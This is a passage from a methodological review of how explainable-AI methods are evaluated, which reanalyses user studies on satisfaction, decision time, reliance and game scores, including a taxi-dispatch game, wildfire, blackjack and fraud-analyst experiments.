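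### The case for measuring satisfaction anyway

Buçinca and colleagues want researchers to keep using ratings, because trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations outside the laboratory. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, similarly argue that how transparent a technology feels to its users affects their trust, satisfaction and use.

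Players of the taxi game could not switch the adviser off, but a working driver can turn it off or stop looking at it. Suppose one display adds 8 points per shift for drivers who use it, but half of all drivers find it so tiresome that they turn it off, so the average gain is 4 points. A display that adds only 5 points but that everyone keeps using would be better, yet a short experiment that measures only points would rank it lower.

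Satisfaction is only a stand-in for behaviour such as choosing to use a display, which a game could measure directly. After playing with both displays, players could choose one for a third trial or play without either. If points were worth money, a wrong choice would cost them money, unlike an inaccurate rating.

High satisfaction can also be a bad sign. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where this is justified. Researchers could test this in the taxi game by secretly giving some players a much worse adviser with the same display. Those players should trust the advice less and be less willing to keep using it. If they are as satisfied as the other players, the display is making bad advice look good.

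## Decision time as a measure

Players of the taxi game took about 14 seconds less per move with ADESSE than with the LIME maps. There are at least four possible reasons. One map may be quicker to read than five. The arrows may help players understand the recommendation sooner. ADESSE may look so convincing that players consider fewer alternatives, or players may click on the recommended cell without thinking. The first two would be benefits, but the last two would be harmless only when the advice is good.

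Researchers also interpret decision time in different ways. Gyevnar and Towers propose it as a rough measure of mental load, which makes a short time a good sign. However, they call it very noisy and warn that it doesn't necessarily correlate with effectiveness. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists how quickly a user accepts a suggestion among the measures of reliance on AI, so a short time could also be a sign of overreliance.

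### Reading time together with reward

| | Higher reward | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per move | The explanation is easier to use, or players accept good advice without thinking | Players think too little or accept bad advice |
| More time per move | Players use the explanation to check the advice | The explanation confuses or distracts players |

If ADESSE's 8-point advantage is real, the taxi result belongs in the top left cell, which has two very different interpretations. The follow rate would help researchers choose between them, especially if they calculated it separately for good and bad advice, because players who accept bad advice as often as good advice are not checking it.

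Decision times also need to be split by whether the recommendation was good or bad. Suppose that 8 of 12 recommendations are good. A player who spends 10 seconds on each good one and 40 seconds on each bad one averages 20 seconds. So does a player who spends 20 seconds on every recommendation, but only the first player seems to notice which advice is bad. A third player who accepts all 12 recommendations in 5 seconds each is much faster than either and still makes 8 good moves, but would make only 4 with an adviser that is right 4 times in 12.

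Researchers can make this split only if they know which recommendations are bad. In the taxi game, they could replace a few good recommendations with bad ones.

### When more time doesn't help

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) analysed decision time separately for correct and incorrect advice. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in 40 pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with recommendations from an AI that was right 28 times. For one group, the disease was mild and the advertised bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but only for very accurate work.

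The decision-time analysis covers cases where a person's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own diagnosis, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds of correctly ignoring it, although the plausible range is from almost no effect to a sevenfold increase. When the AI was right, the same increase cut the odds of correctly accepting its advice by 42%.

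The high-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI's help and accepted more of its wrong advice, without becoming more accurate overall. Johnson reports the difference in time as significant, but a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. The published estimates imply that decision time in the high-stakes group had almost no relationship with whether people resisted wrong advice, so they don't support Johnson's conclusion that people in this group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

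Slow decisions can also be a sign of difficulty. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of scoring rules for training a software agent. They chose the better rule 65% of the time when they saw only the rules, 93% when they also saw a number for how well each rule agreed with an expert's ranking of example games, and 95% when they saw both this number and a chart.

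People took an average of 661 (presumably seconds) to choose without help, 334 with the number, and 393 with both the number and the chart. These differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six people took longer without help and still chose worse. Three others chose perfectly without help, and faster than with the number and the chart, probably because the additional information just gave them more to read. The times also leave out the work of producing the expert's ranking, so they understate the total work behind the help.

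### Explanations that people barely read

A short decision time may mean that the person hardly used the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) describes an online experiment in which people predicted whether university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had influenced the AI, either as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people.

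Participants took less than 5 seconds over the final choice in 45% of cases. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who took this test missed it. The test was harsh because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, in which everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed. People generally spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. A taxi player who already wants to drive east and sees that the recommended cell is in that direction may likewise click without looking at the explanation.

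Final choices that took less than 2 seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Researchers therefore can't simply assume that fast answers are careless or wrong. Easy cases probably take less time, though, so the difference doesn't show that haste improves decisions.

The format of the explanation greatly affected decision time, even though all three formats conveyed the same kind of information. Compared with no explanation, highlights multiplied the time for the final choice by 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and the text by 4.0. The text and the chart also made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. But among people without prior experience of AI, those who saw the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%), so they spent longer on the explanation without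 getting much better at judging the advice.

People who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it. Spillner and colleagues report an 18% reduction for each doubling of that time, but their other results suggest they used natural logarithms, in which case the figure would be about 13%. They think people become attached to a choice they have thought about in detail. Yet they also suggest that people who take longer are less sure of their answer, which should make them easier to persuade. Decision time alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is attached to their choice or unsure of it.

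### Decisions under time pressure

Experiments with a timer can test whether hurrying people makes them accept more bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for sick aliens using a list of symptoms and rules. The best medicine scored 1, a suitable but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short explanation each time.

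In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw one countdown for the session and another for a recommended limit of one minute per alien. The second countdown turned red at zero, but people could continue. Some people saw the advice immediately, and others had to give their own answer first. The table shows how the averages differed without and with the timers. It omits a group that received a random mixture of conditions.

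| | Average score, without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Accepted inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster than those who answered first, and about as accurate. Their average scores and times work out to roughly 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.8 for those who answered first. Judged only on time and score, showing the advice first was better, but the timers also made this group accept significantly more poor advice (p = 0.008). This did little harm because the AI was usually right, and it would do more harm with a worse AI.

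Professionals may react similarly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts relied more on the AI when time was short. They did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often under time pressure, but when they did, their errors were larger. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that time pressure weakened another bias, the tendency to give more weight to AI advice that matches one's own mistaken estimate.

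Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which it did and another in which people relied less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied less on the AI. Perhaps people in a hurry settle for whichever answer they already have, the AI's or their own. The taxi players had no timer, so these findings are only indirect evidence about why those players were faster with ADESSE.

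### Measuring the time

Researchers have to decide whether to start the clock when the previous move ends, when the recommendation appears, or when the whole explanation is on the screen. They also have to decide whether to report time per action or per game. A total for the game may include pauses between moves, while an average per action doesn't show how players speed up. If a player spends 150 seconds on the first move, while working out what the display means, and 40 seconds on each of the other eleven, the average is 49 seconds. A driver who used the same display for months would soon need only 40 seconds per move. Five unfamiliar maps probably take longer to work out than one, so a trial of twelve moves may exaggerate how much time ADESSE would save in regular use. Reporting the time for each move would show this effect.

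Taking longer also didn't reduce the taxi players' scores, since they had twelve moves however long they took. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) instead set a time limit in an image classification task and counted how many images people completed. This penalizes wasted time, but it may also encourage people to rush.

Decision times are usually skewed, with many short times and a few very long ones. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the final choice took 13.2 seconds on average, but the median was only 5.9. The median is the middle value, so one very long time, such as that of a player who stops to answer the phone, hardly affects it. Analysing the logarithms of the times also reduces the influence of very long ones, and it compares times by their ratio. A player who goes from 100 seconds to 75 then counts as improving as much as one who goes from 20 to 15, since both saved a quarter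 of their time. The ordinary average still matters to a taxi company, because it pays for the long decisions too.

Idle players are unlikely to explain the taxi result. Over 12 moves and 28 players, a difference of 14 seconds per move adds up to about 79 minutes. Breaks would account for this only if players took nearly sixteen of them, each five minutes long and all during trials with the LIME maps. A few breaks could still have added a lot of noise.

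Researchers can exclude distracted participants, but they should set the rules before looking at the results. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than 3 seconds on at least three questions, or far longer on one question than on the rest. The first rule makes sense for puzzles that normally take about a minute, but in the dropout experiment it would have removed many people whose quick answers were as good as anyone's.

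Practice also makes decision times harder to compare when the same people go through several conditions. In the smaller alien experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. People who saw the advice first averaged 48 seconds without timers and 39 with them, a gap of 9 seconds. In the larger experiment, where each person worked either with or without timers, the gap was 35 seconds. Block lengths also differed between the two experiments, but Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked under a timer stayed fast after it disappeared. If taxi players similarly kept the pace of their first trial, the taxi experiment underestimated the time ADESSE saves.

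### Were taxi players waiting for the computer?

The taxi result may also partly reflect time players spent waiting for explanations rather than thinking. On a 20 by 20 grid, the LIME maps took an average of 10.0 seconds to compute on the researchers' laptop, while an ADESSE explanation took 1.3 seconds. If the game generated explanations during play while the clock was running, players may have waited 8.7 seconds longer per move with the LIME maps, which would account for more than 60% of the difference in decision time.

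Subtracting 8.7 seconds from every player's difference leaves an average saving of 5.3 seconds. The standard error stays at 4.81, because subtracting a constant doesn't change how much the differences vary. The t value falls from 2.92 to about 1.1 (5.3 / 4.81) and the p-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.28, so the only significant result on players' behaviour would no longer be significant.

Schleibaum and colleagues don't report when timing started or whether the game generated explanations live. They could have prepared the maps in advance. If the player's moves don't affect the rest of the city, one episode requires at most 4,800 sets of maps (up to 400 locations at each of twelve steps), which would take about 13 hours to compute. This is practical for a few fixed episodes, but much less so if every trial started in a different place and at a different hour.

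The correction of 8.7 seconds could also be too small or too large. A slower computer would have made the waits longer. But players who could already see the grid and the recommended cell may have used the wait to think, so removing it would not have saved them the full 8.7 seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the published times are seconds per move, as the description suggests. If they were seconds per trial, a move with the LIME maps would have taken 4.4 seconds on average. That is too short to include a 10-second wait, so the problem would not arise.

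If the maps were generated live, players would have waited about two minutes in each LIME trial. Starting the clock only after the maps appeared would have kept this wait out of the measured times, but the wait could still have annoyed players and lowered their ratings of the LIME maps.

The code should show whether the game generated explanations live. If the logs contain a time for each move, a LIME move of 2 or 3 seconds on similar hardware would also show that the clock did not include the wait. In a new experiment, researchers could avoid the problem by preparing both explanations in advance and starting the clock when the display is complete.

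## Game experiments that measure achieved reward

Game scores are harder to dispute than questionnaire answers, but the taxi players' average of 98 with ADESSE, like any score, means little without others for comparison.

### Four scores to compare

We can learn little about an explanation from the score a person and an adviser achieve together unless we have three other scores for comparison. The person's score alone shows whether the adviser helps at all. The adviser's score alone shows whether it is worth having a person make the final choice. The best attainable score shows how much room is left for improvement.

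Suppose a game has ten decisions, each with one right move worth 10 points, so the best attainable score is 100. The adviser recommends the right move eight times out of ten and would score 80 alone. A person playing alone finds six right moves and scores 60. A player who rejects a bad recommendation finds the right move half the time.

| What the player sees | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Right moves found after rejecting bad advice | Points |
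|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | – | 70 |
| Explanation that makes good advice look odd | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | – | 50 |
| Explanation that exposes bad advice | 7 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 80 |

The first explanation lowers the player's score by 20 points, which leaves them worse off than with no adviser. The second raises the score by 10 points. Both reduce the follow rate from 90% of recommendations to 70%, so a researcher could not distinguish the harmful explanation from the helpful one by the follow rate alone.

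A player who rejects good advice in this game always loses 10 points, but one who rejects bad advice gains only 5 on average, because the player still has to find something better. If an explanation makes players more sceptical, they must reject two more bad recommendations for every extra good one they reject, just to break even. That is hard to achieve when the adviser is right four times out of five.

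### The value of an explanation in a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) generalize this kind of comparison in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves performance on a defined decision. Researchers must therefore specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the score for each action in each state, and how likely each state is given what the person can see.

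Their reference point is an ideal decision-maker who knows all these probabilities and always picks the action with the highest expected score. This decision-maker gains nothing from most explanations. LIME and SHAP, for example, compute their output from the model's inputs and its prediction, so someone who already sees both and draws every possible conclusion from them learns nothing more from the explanation. Such an explanation can help people only if they don't make full use of the inputs and prediction, which is probably the case.

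The theorem doesn't cover ADESSE's demand map, which showed players information that they could not otherwise see.

Guo and colleagues define three values. Suppose a driver chooses between the station and the park each morning, and earns a point for picking the one with passengers. The station has the passengers 60% of the time, so a driver who always goes there averages 0.60, which is the first value. The second is the average for an ideal driver who also uses the weather and traffic data on the screen, which might be 0.90. The third is the average for real drivers who see the same data, which might be 0.75 without an explanation and 0.80 with one.

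| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic: the most that anyone could gain from the information on the screen | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Human-complementary: the part that people's own decisions don't already capture | 0.90 − 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Behavioural: the change when people get the explanation | 0.80 − 0.75 | 0.05 |

A gain of 0.05 is a third of what the drivers were missing. The behavioural value can also be negative, as in the example where the explanation made good advice look odd.

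The second calculation is slightly simplified, because Guo and colleagues use the score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve from knowing only what people chose, which may be higher than people's own score. For example, the choices of a driver who is wrong nine mornings out of ten are very informative, because the ideal decision-maker can do the opposite.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the first two values before testing the explanation. If an ideal decision-maker would gain little from the information, an experiment on that task can't show much about explanations. Researchers who skip this step and find no benefit won't know whether the explanation or the task was the reason.

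Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions were only slightly more informative than a fixed guess, and highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by at most 2 points. They found that the explanations in the second experiment contained almost no useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, so the lack of benefit was predictable.

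In another result from the hotel reviews, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), so much of the benefit of the real highlights may have had nothing to do with their content. Estimating how much room there is for improvement is less helpful here, so it doesn't replace a placebic baseline.

A reader of Hullman's post raised a more basic objection, that people should sometimes be given an explanation even if it makes their decision score worse. Suppose an AI counsellor advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. Some students might enrol out of indignation, which would count as a worse decision when scored by regret. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the score leaves out something important. Players in a game are told what to maximise, so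 this problem mostly arises when researchers apply the results outside games.

The best attainable score is also hard to calculate in long games, because each move changes what is possible later. Researchers can compute it exactly for the last moves of a board game, but for a city full of taxis they would have to estimate it from simulations.

### Higher scores without explanations

The largest of these game experiments gave players no explanations. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play 16,000 games about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other burning tiles may spread the fire to their neighbours. The final score is the number of tiles that never caught fire.

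The AI decides which tiles the player may choose from, rather than recommending one. It estimates a Q-value for each burning tile and rescales these values so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player can pick any tile whose value is within a set distance of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. If four tiles have values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10, a distance of 0.1 leaves the first two and 0.3 leaves the first three. A distance of 1 leaves all four, so the player effectively plays without the AI's help.

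Each person played ten games, with distances assigned at random. The best results came at a distance of about 0.1. Straitouri and colleagues report a reward 29.65% higher than people achieved alone and 2.31% higher than the AI achieved alone.

The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so a reward 30% higher means about 30% fewer tiles lost. If people alone lost 40 tiles per game, the AI alone would lose about 28.8, and people with the narrowed choice would lose about 28.1. Nearly all the improvement over people alone came from the AI, and the person's choice saved less than one additional tile.

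The advantage over the AI may also be slightly exaggerated. The researchers tried about 40 distances and reported the best, which probably did well partly by luck. The shortest distances practically let the AI play alone, so the best distance was very unlikely to do worse than the AI. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers combined games with distances from 0.08 to 0.12, but they had picked that range because it did well.

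Still, an explanation meant to raise scores should be compared with simpler methods like this one. Narrowing the choice prevents players from rejecting good advice in favour of a terrible move, and it gives them nothing to read. But they can't overrule the AI when they have information it lacks. This hardly mattered in the wildfire game, where players had the same information about the forest as the AI. A taxi driver, however, would be stuck if the AI had no record of a road closure and permitted only moves that led to the closed road.

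*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested an algorithm that finds simple rules of play and gives them to people as tips. Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk managed a virtual kitchen, and a tip improved their performance in both versions of the game. A tip resembles an explanation of strategy without a recommendation for each move, and players could ignore it. The researchers found that tips can capture insights that people struggle to learn by themselves, because the consequences of a decision may appear only much later.

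### Partners that announce their plans

In some games, the player works with an AI partner that acts on its own, and the explanations describe what the partner is doing. These explanations can raise the score only by improving coordination, because the partner gives no advice for the player to accept or refuse.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations from an AI partner in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The partner collected or made resources for the player. Some players saw the partner's current status, and others saw the full decision tree it used to choose its actions. In the first experiment, status messages helped people understand the partner's behaviour (p < 0.05). In the second, novices performed better with status messages but not with the decision tree, while experts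 performed worse with explanations.

Paleja and colleagues suspect that attending to the explanations hurt experts' play more than understanding the partner better helped it. This is plausible, but the researchers divided players into novices and experts after the experiment, based on how well they had played, and a split fixed beforehand would be more convincing. Players also rated the partner more highly when it explained itself, whether or not they performed better.

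In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested a similar idea in Overcooked, where a person and an AI partner make soup in a cramped kitchen. They divided 38 people into three groups. One group played without explanations, one read short messages such as "Now I'll" followed by the partner's next task, and one heard the same messages. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

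People without explanations averaged 125 points, and those with explanations averaged 114 (p = 0.136). The 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 25 points worse with explanations to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a large benefit, but the explanations could have lowered scores substantially or made no difference.

Scores rose by an average of 9.3 points per session with explanations and 4.6 without (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest explanations may help people adapt to the partner. But if scores rose steadily, the group with explanations would have started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 points behind. Perhaps the messages distracted people at first and they learned to ignore them. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later sessions.

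The clearest result was in how players rated their bond with the partner on a seven-point scale: 4.65 for the silent partner, 4.26 for the one that wrote messages and 3.23 for the one that spoke. The difference between groups remained significant after correction for testing 13 scales. The partner reconsidered its task many times a second, so it often announced one thing and did another. The researchers think that speech made people expect a commitment the partner couldn't keep. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between browsers, could also have affected the ratings, and only ten people heard it.

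### Lemonade and blackjack

Two other games come closer to the taxi experiment, because the player receives a recommendation and may refuse it. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) describes a game in which 449 people ran a lemonade stand. Each day they saw a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time and chose how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, and each coin was worth 2 US cents. From the third day, after the player had chosen a number of cups, an adviser suggested one.

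Everyone received the same quality of advice, but its description varied between five groups. Some people read only that a human expert or an algorithm recommended, for example, 6 cups. Others also read that the algorithm used data from lemonade stands over several years, and some of them saw either a longer list of data or a claim of 90% certainty. The advice was perfect except on the seventh day, when it recommended 10 cups and no customers wanted any.

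The share of players who took the advice fell from 85.5% on that day to 61% on the next. It fell by 41% in the group that saw the algorithm's advice without an explanation, but by 16% in the group that saw the longer list of data and 21% in the group that saw the claim of certainty. Ben David and colleagues do not report earnings for each group, so we don't know directly whether the explanations raised players' earnings.

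Under the game's rules, a player who makes the best use of the forecast would earn about 1.6 coins a day on average, and one who follows perfect advice would earn about 2.5. Accepting good advice was therefore worth a little over 0.8 coins a day to a sensible player. If an explanation persuaded another 20% of players to accept it, average earnings would rise by about 0.17 coins a day, or a third of a US cent.

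The bad advice also did little harm. Players who followed it lost 5 coins, but the forecast that day was sunny, so a sensible player without the advice would have made 9 cups and lost 4.5. Players who then stopped following the adviser gave up more over the next few days than the error had cost them, so in this game players earned more if they were persuaded to keep following it. However, the explanations couldn't have helped players recognise a bad recommendation, because the wording was no different on the day of the error.

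*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a blackjack experiment in which an AI suggested moves based on a picture of the cards. The AI explained each suggestion by listing its reading of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, so players could see if it had misread one. The researchers compared an AI that chose the right move 99% of the time in tests with one that did so 81% of the time.

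The 104 players each played their first game without the AI and the next 14 with it. In the first game, they made the correct move, according to a strategy guide, 74.4% of the time.

| | Recommendation only | With the list of what the AI saw |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Inaccurate AI | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Furby and colleagues report that the explanations significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.042). They used a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

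Other results also make the benefit less certain. Some groups had the same list plus sliders for correcting what the AI saw, and some of these also had heatmaps. With the accurate AI, players in these groups chose correctly 83% to 87% of the time, about the same as players with no explanation. Either the extra tools cancelled the benefit of the list, or the group that scored 91% was partly lucky. Each of the eight groups had only about 13 people.

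The list helped less with the inaccurate AI than with the accurate one, although the groups are too small for a firm conclusion. If the list worked by exposing the AI's mistakes, it should have helped more with the inaccurate AI. Perhaps it mainly made people more confident in good advice. Even the best group scored well below the accurate AI's test result, so these players probably still rejected a good deal of sound advice.

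No game in this group provides all the scores needed to judge an explanation.

| Game | Person alone | AI alone | AI's help without explanation | AI's help with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overcooked | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lemonade stand | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Blackjack | First game only | In tests | Yes | Yes |
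| Taxi | No | In tests | No | Yes, two kinds |

The blackjack experiment comes closest, but its score for people alone is from their first game, when they had the least practice.

### After the adviser is gone

Players earned all these scores while the AI was still helping them. An explanation might also teach people to play better without the AI, which Shymanski and colleagues tried to test in their chess and pension experiments. Drivers need that skill if their AI adviser breaks down, but may not if it is always available.

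Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, measured reward in Othello with and without AI help. Players finished a game from a difficult position while chatting with an AI coach, then finished two similar games without it. The coach, based on the language model GPT-5.5, knew the best next move and would reveal it on request. In the first game, 111 people with the coach ended with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for 100 people who played alone (p < 0.001).

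In the later games without the coach, the first group had only 0.25 discs more (95% interval: 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more), so probably less than a fifth of the original 5.7-disc gain carried over. People who had used the coach nevertheless rated their success in these games higher (2.95 against 2.51 out of 7).

People who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who often asked for the best move did better in the assisted game but worse afterwards, while those who explained their own thinking to the coach did better only afterwards. Li and colleagues picked two players as extreme cases. One asked only for moves, won the assisted game with 33 discs and then averaged 24 without the coach. The other asked about general principles but never for a move, lost the assisted game with 19 discs and then averaged 36.

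The coach's replies followed a similar pattern. Players tended to do better later when more of the replies described the position on the board, and worse when more of them supplied the best move. We would expect this if players learn from explanations but not from being given the answer. But players largely determined which kind of reply they got, and people who like thinking about the board may both ask better questions and learn more. The researchers found no link between thinking aloud and their measures of earlier skill, but they acknowledge they can't rule out that a more general tendency to engage with the game explains the results. Randomly assigning players to a coach that explains or one that only gives answers would test whether the kind of reply causes the difference.

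If the pattern is causal, an experiment that measures reward only while players receive advice could favour the wrong explanation. Players who see a display telling them exactly where to go may score highest with the advice but learn the least from it. Researchers can easily check this by adding one round without advice at the end.

### Luck, ceilings and pay

Luck affects the score in most of these games. In the wildfire game, a tile with three trees has a 30% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, so with two burning neighbours the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Two players can therefore make identical moves and lose very different amounts of forest. Straitouri and colleagues collected 400 games for each distance, so most of the luck averaged out. In the taxi experiment, each player had only one trial per explanation.

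Researchers can also reduce the effect of luck by scoring decisions instead of results. Furby and colleagues did this in blackjack by counting correct moves, so a player who made the right choice and drew a bad card was not penalized. But this method counts minor and serious mistakes equally. A better measure would be the expected number of points lost by each move. In the taxi game, calculating this loss from the adviser's own Q-values would give players a perfect score for following its advice, even when the advice was wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem by simulating many continuations after each move, if the simulator were independent of the adviser's estimates.

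The taxi players' high scores left limited room for improvement, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Researchers can allow for it by expressing a gain as a share of the remaining room. In blackjack, the explanations removed 42% of players' errors with the accurate AI, but only 15% with the inaccurate one. The taxi players' 8 extra points were 27% of the gap between their average with the LIME maps and the maximum of 120. They were probably a larger share of the points that players could realistically have gained, because finding a passenger on every step takes luck.

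Fernandes and Sardinha suspect something like a ceiling effect in Overcooked, because their players were experienced gamers who may have found the best strategy without help. A ceiling effect can't fully account for the results, since scores were still rising in every group. If explanations mostly help beginners, as the Minecraft results suggest, researchers who recruit students and gamers will tend to underestimate how much explanations help.

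Finally, payment affects how hard people try and which risks they take. In the wildfire game, everyone earned £9 an hour and the top 10% of players received double. This encourages people to play well, but it also rewards gambling. A player just below the cutoff can gain from a risky move that lowers their average score, and one far below it has little reason to keep trying. A fixed payment per point avoids both problems, but it has to be large enough for players to notice. In the lemonade game, an improvement was worth less than 2 US cents a day, which is probably too little.

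Better experiments need not be expensive. The wildfire experiment cost £5,280, or £3.30 per person. At that price, a taxi experiment with the roughly 270 players needed to detect a benefit of 4 points would cost about £900.

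## Results from workplaces, other tasks and pooled studies

Working taxi drivers differ from players of the taxi game in ways that could change how useful an explanation is. A wrong move costs drivers money. Drivers who know the city have less to learn from a demand map, and they may have information the adviser lacks, such as when a concert ends. They would also see the same display for months, while players saw each one for about ten minutes. Drivers who dislike the display can ignore it or turn it off.

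These differences don't all support the same conclusion. For example, experience may also help people notice when an explanation makes no sense. Experiments with fraud analysts, factory workers and radiologists give some idea of how professionals respond. But none lasted for months, and the participants judged old orders and stored images, so their mistakes had no real consequences.

### Fraud analysts

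An online retailer uses an AI model to score each order's risk of fraud. Software approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to judge 1,300 past orders, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the order details, then also the AI's score, and finally the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six inputs, in red if they raised the fraud score and in green if they lowered it.

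The analysts were right 62% of the time with the order details alone, 51% with the score added, and 57% to 60% with both the score and explanations. Random guessing would give 50%. The improvement from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, although a later paper by some of the same researchers describes it as significant.

That paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), reports a more realistic experiment with the same three analysts, who reviewed orders they had not seen before. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the analysts' actual work, and the analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague. They judged 500 orders in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were controls, in which the explanations listed either random inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the last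 two digits of an internet address.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money:

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × legitimate orders blocked + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × all legitimate orders)

All three quantities are in dollars. The 4 stands for the sale plus three times its value in future purchases. Blocking a legitimate order costs 0.8 of its value, because the shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent order therefore costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate one of the same value. The researchers chose these weights after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts.

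| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per order | Seconds without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 | 44 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 | 38 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 | 49 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 | 42 |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 | 49 |
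| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 | 53 |

No explanation significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy compared with the score alone. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations, but this difference wasn't significant either. The explanations slowed the analysts down (p = 0.03 for the three methods combined).

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because someone who approved every order without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition.

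The published times apparently include a ten-minute penalty for every order passed to a senior colleague. The last column of the table gives the times without this penalty, calculated from the published share of such orders. The score alone reduced the published time by 28 seconds per order, but about 22 seconds of that came from passing fewer orders to senior colleagues, so the analysts worked only about 6 seconds faster.

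The last column shows that, without the penalty, the analysts spent about as long with random inputs as with SHAP. This also casts doubt on Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that the analysts were faster with random inputs because they had learned to ignore explanations by then.

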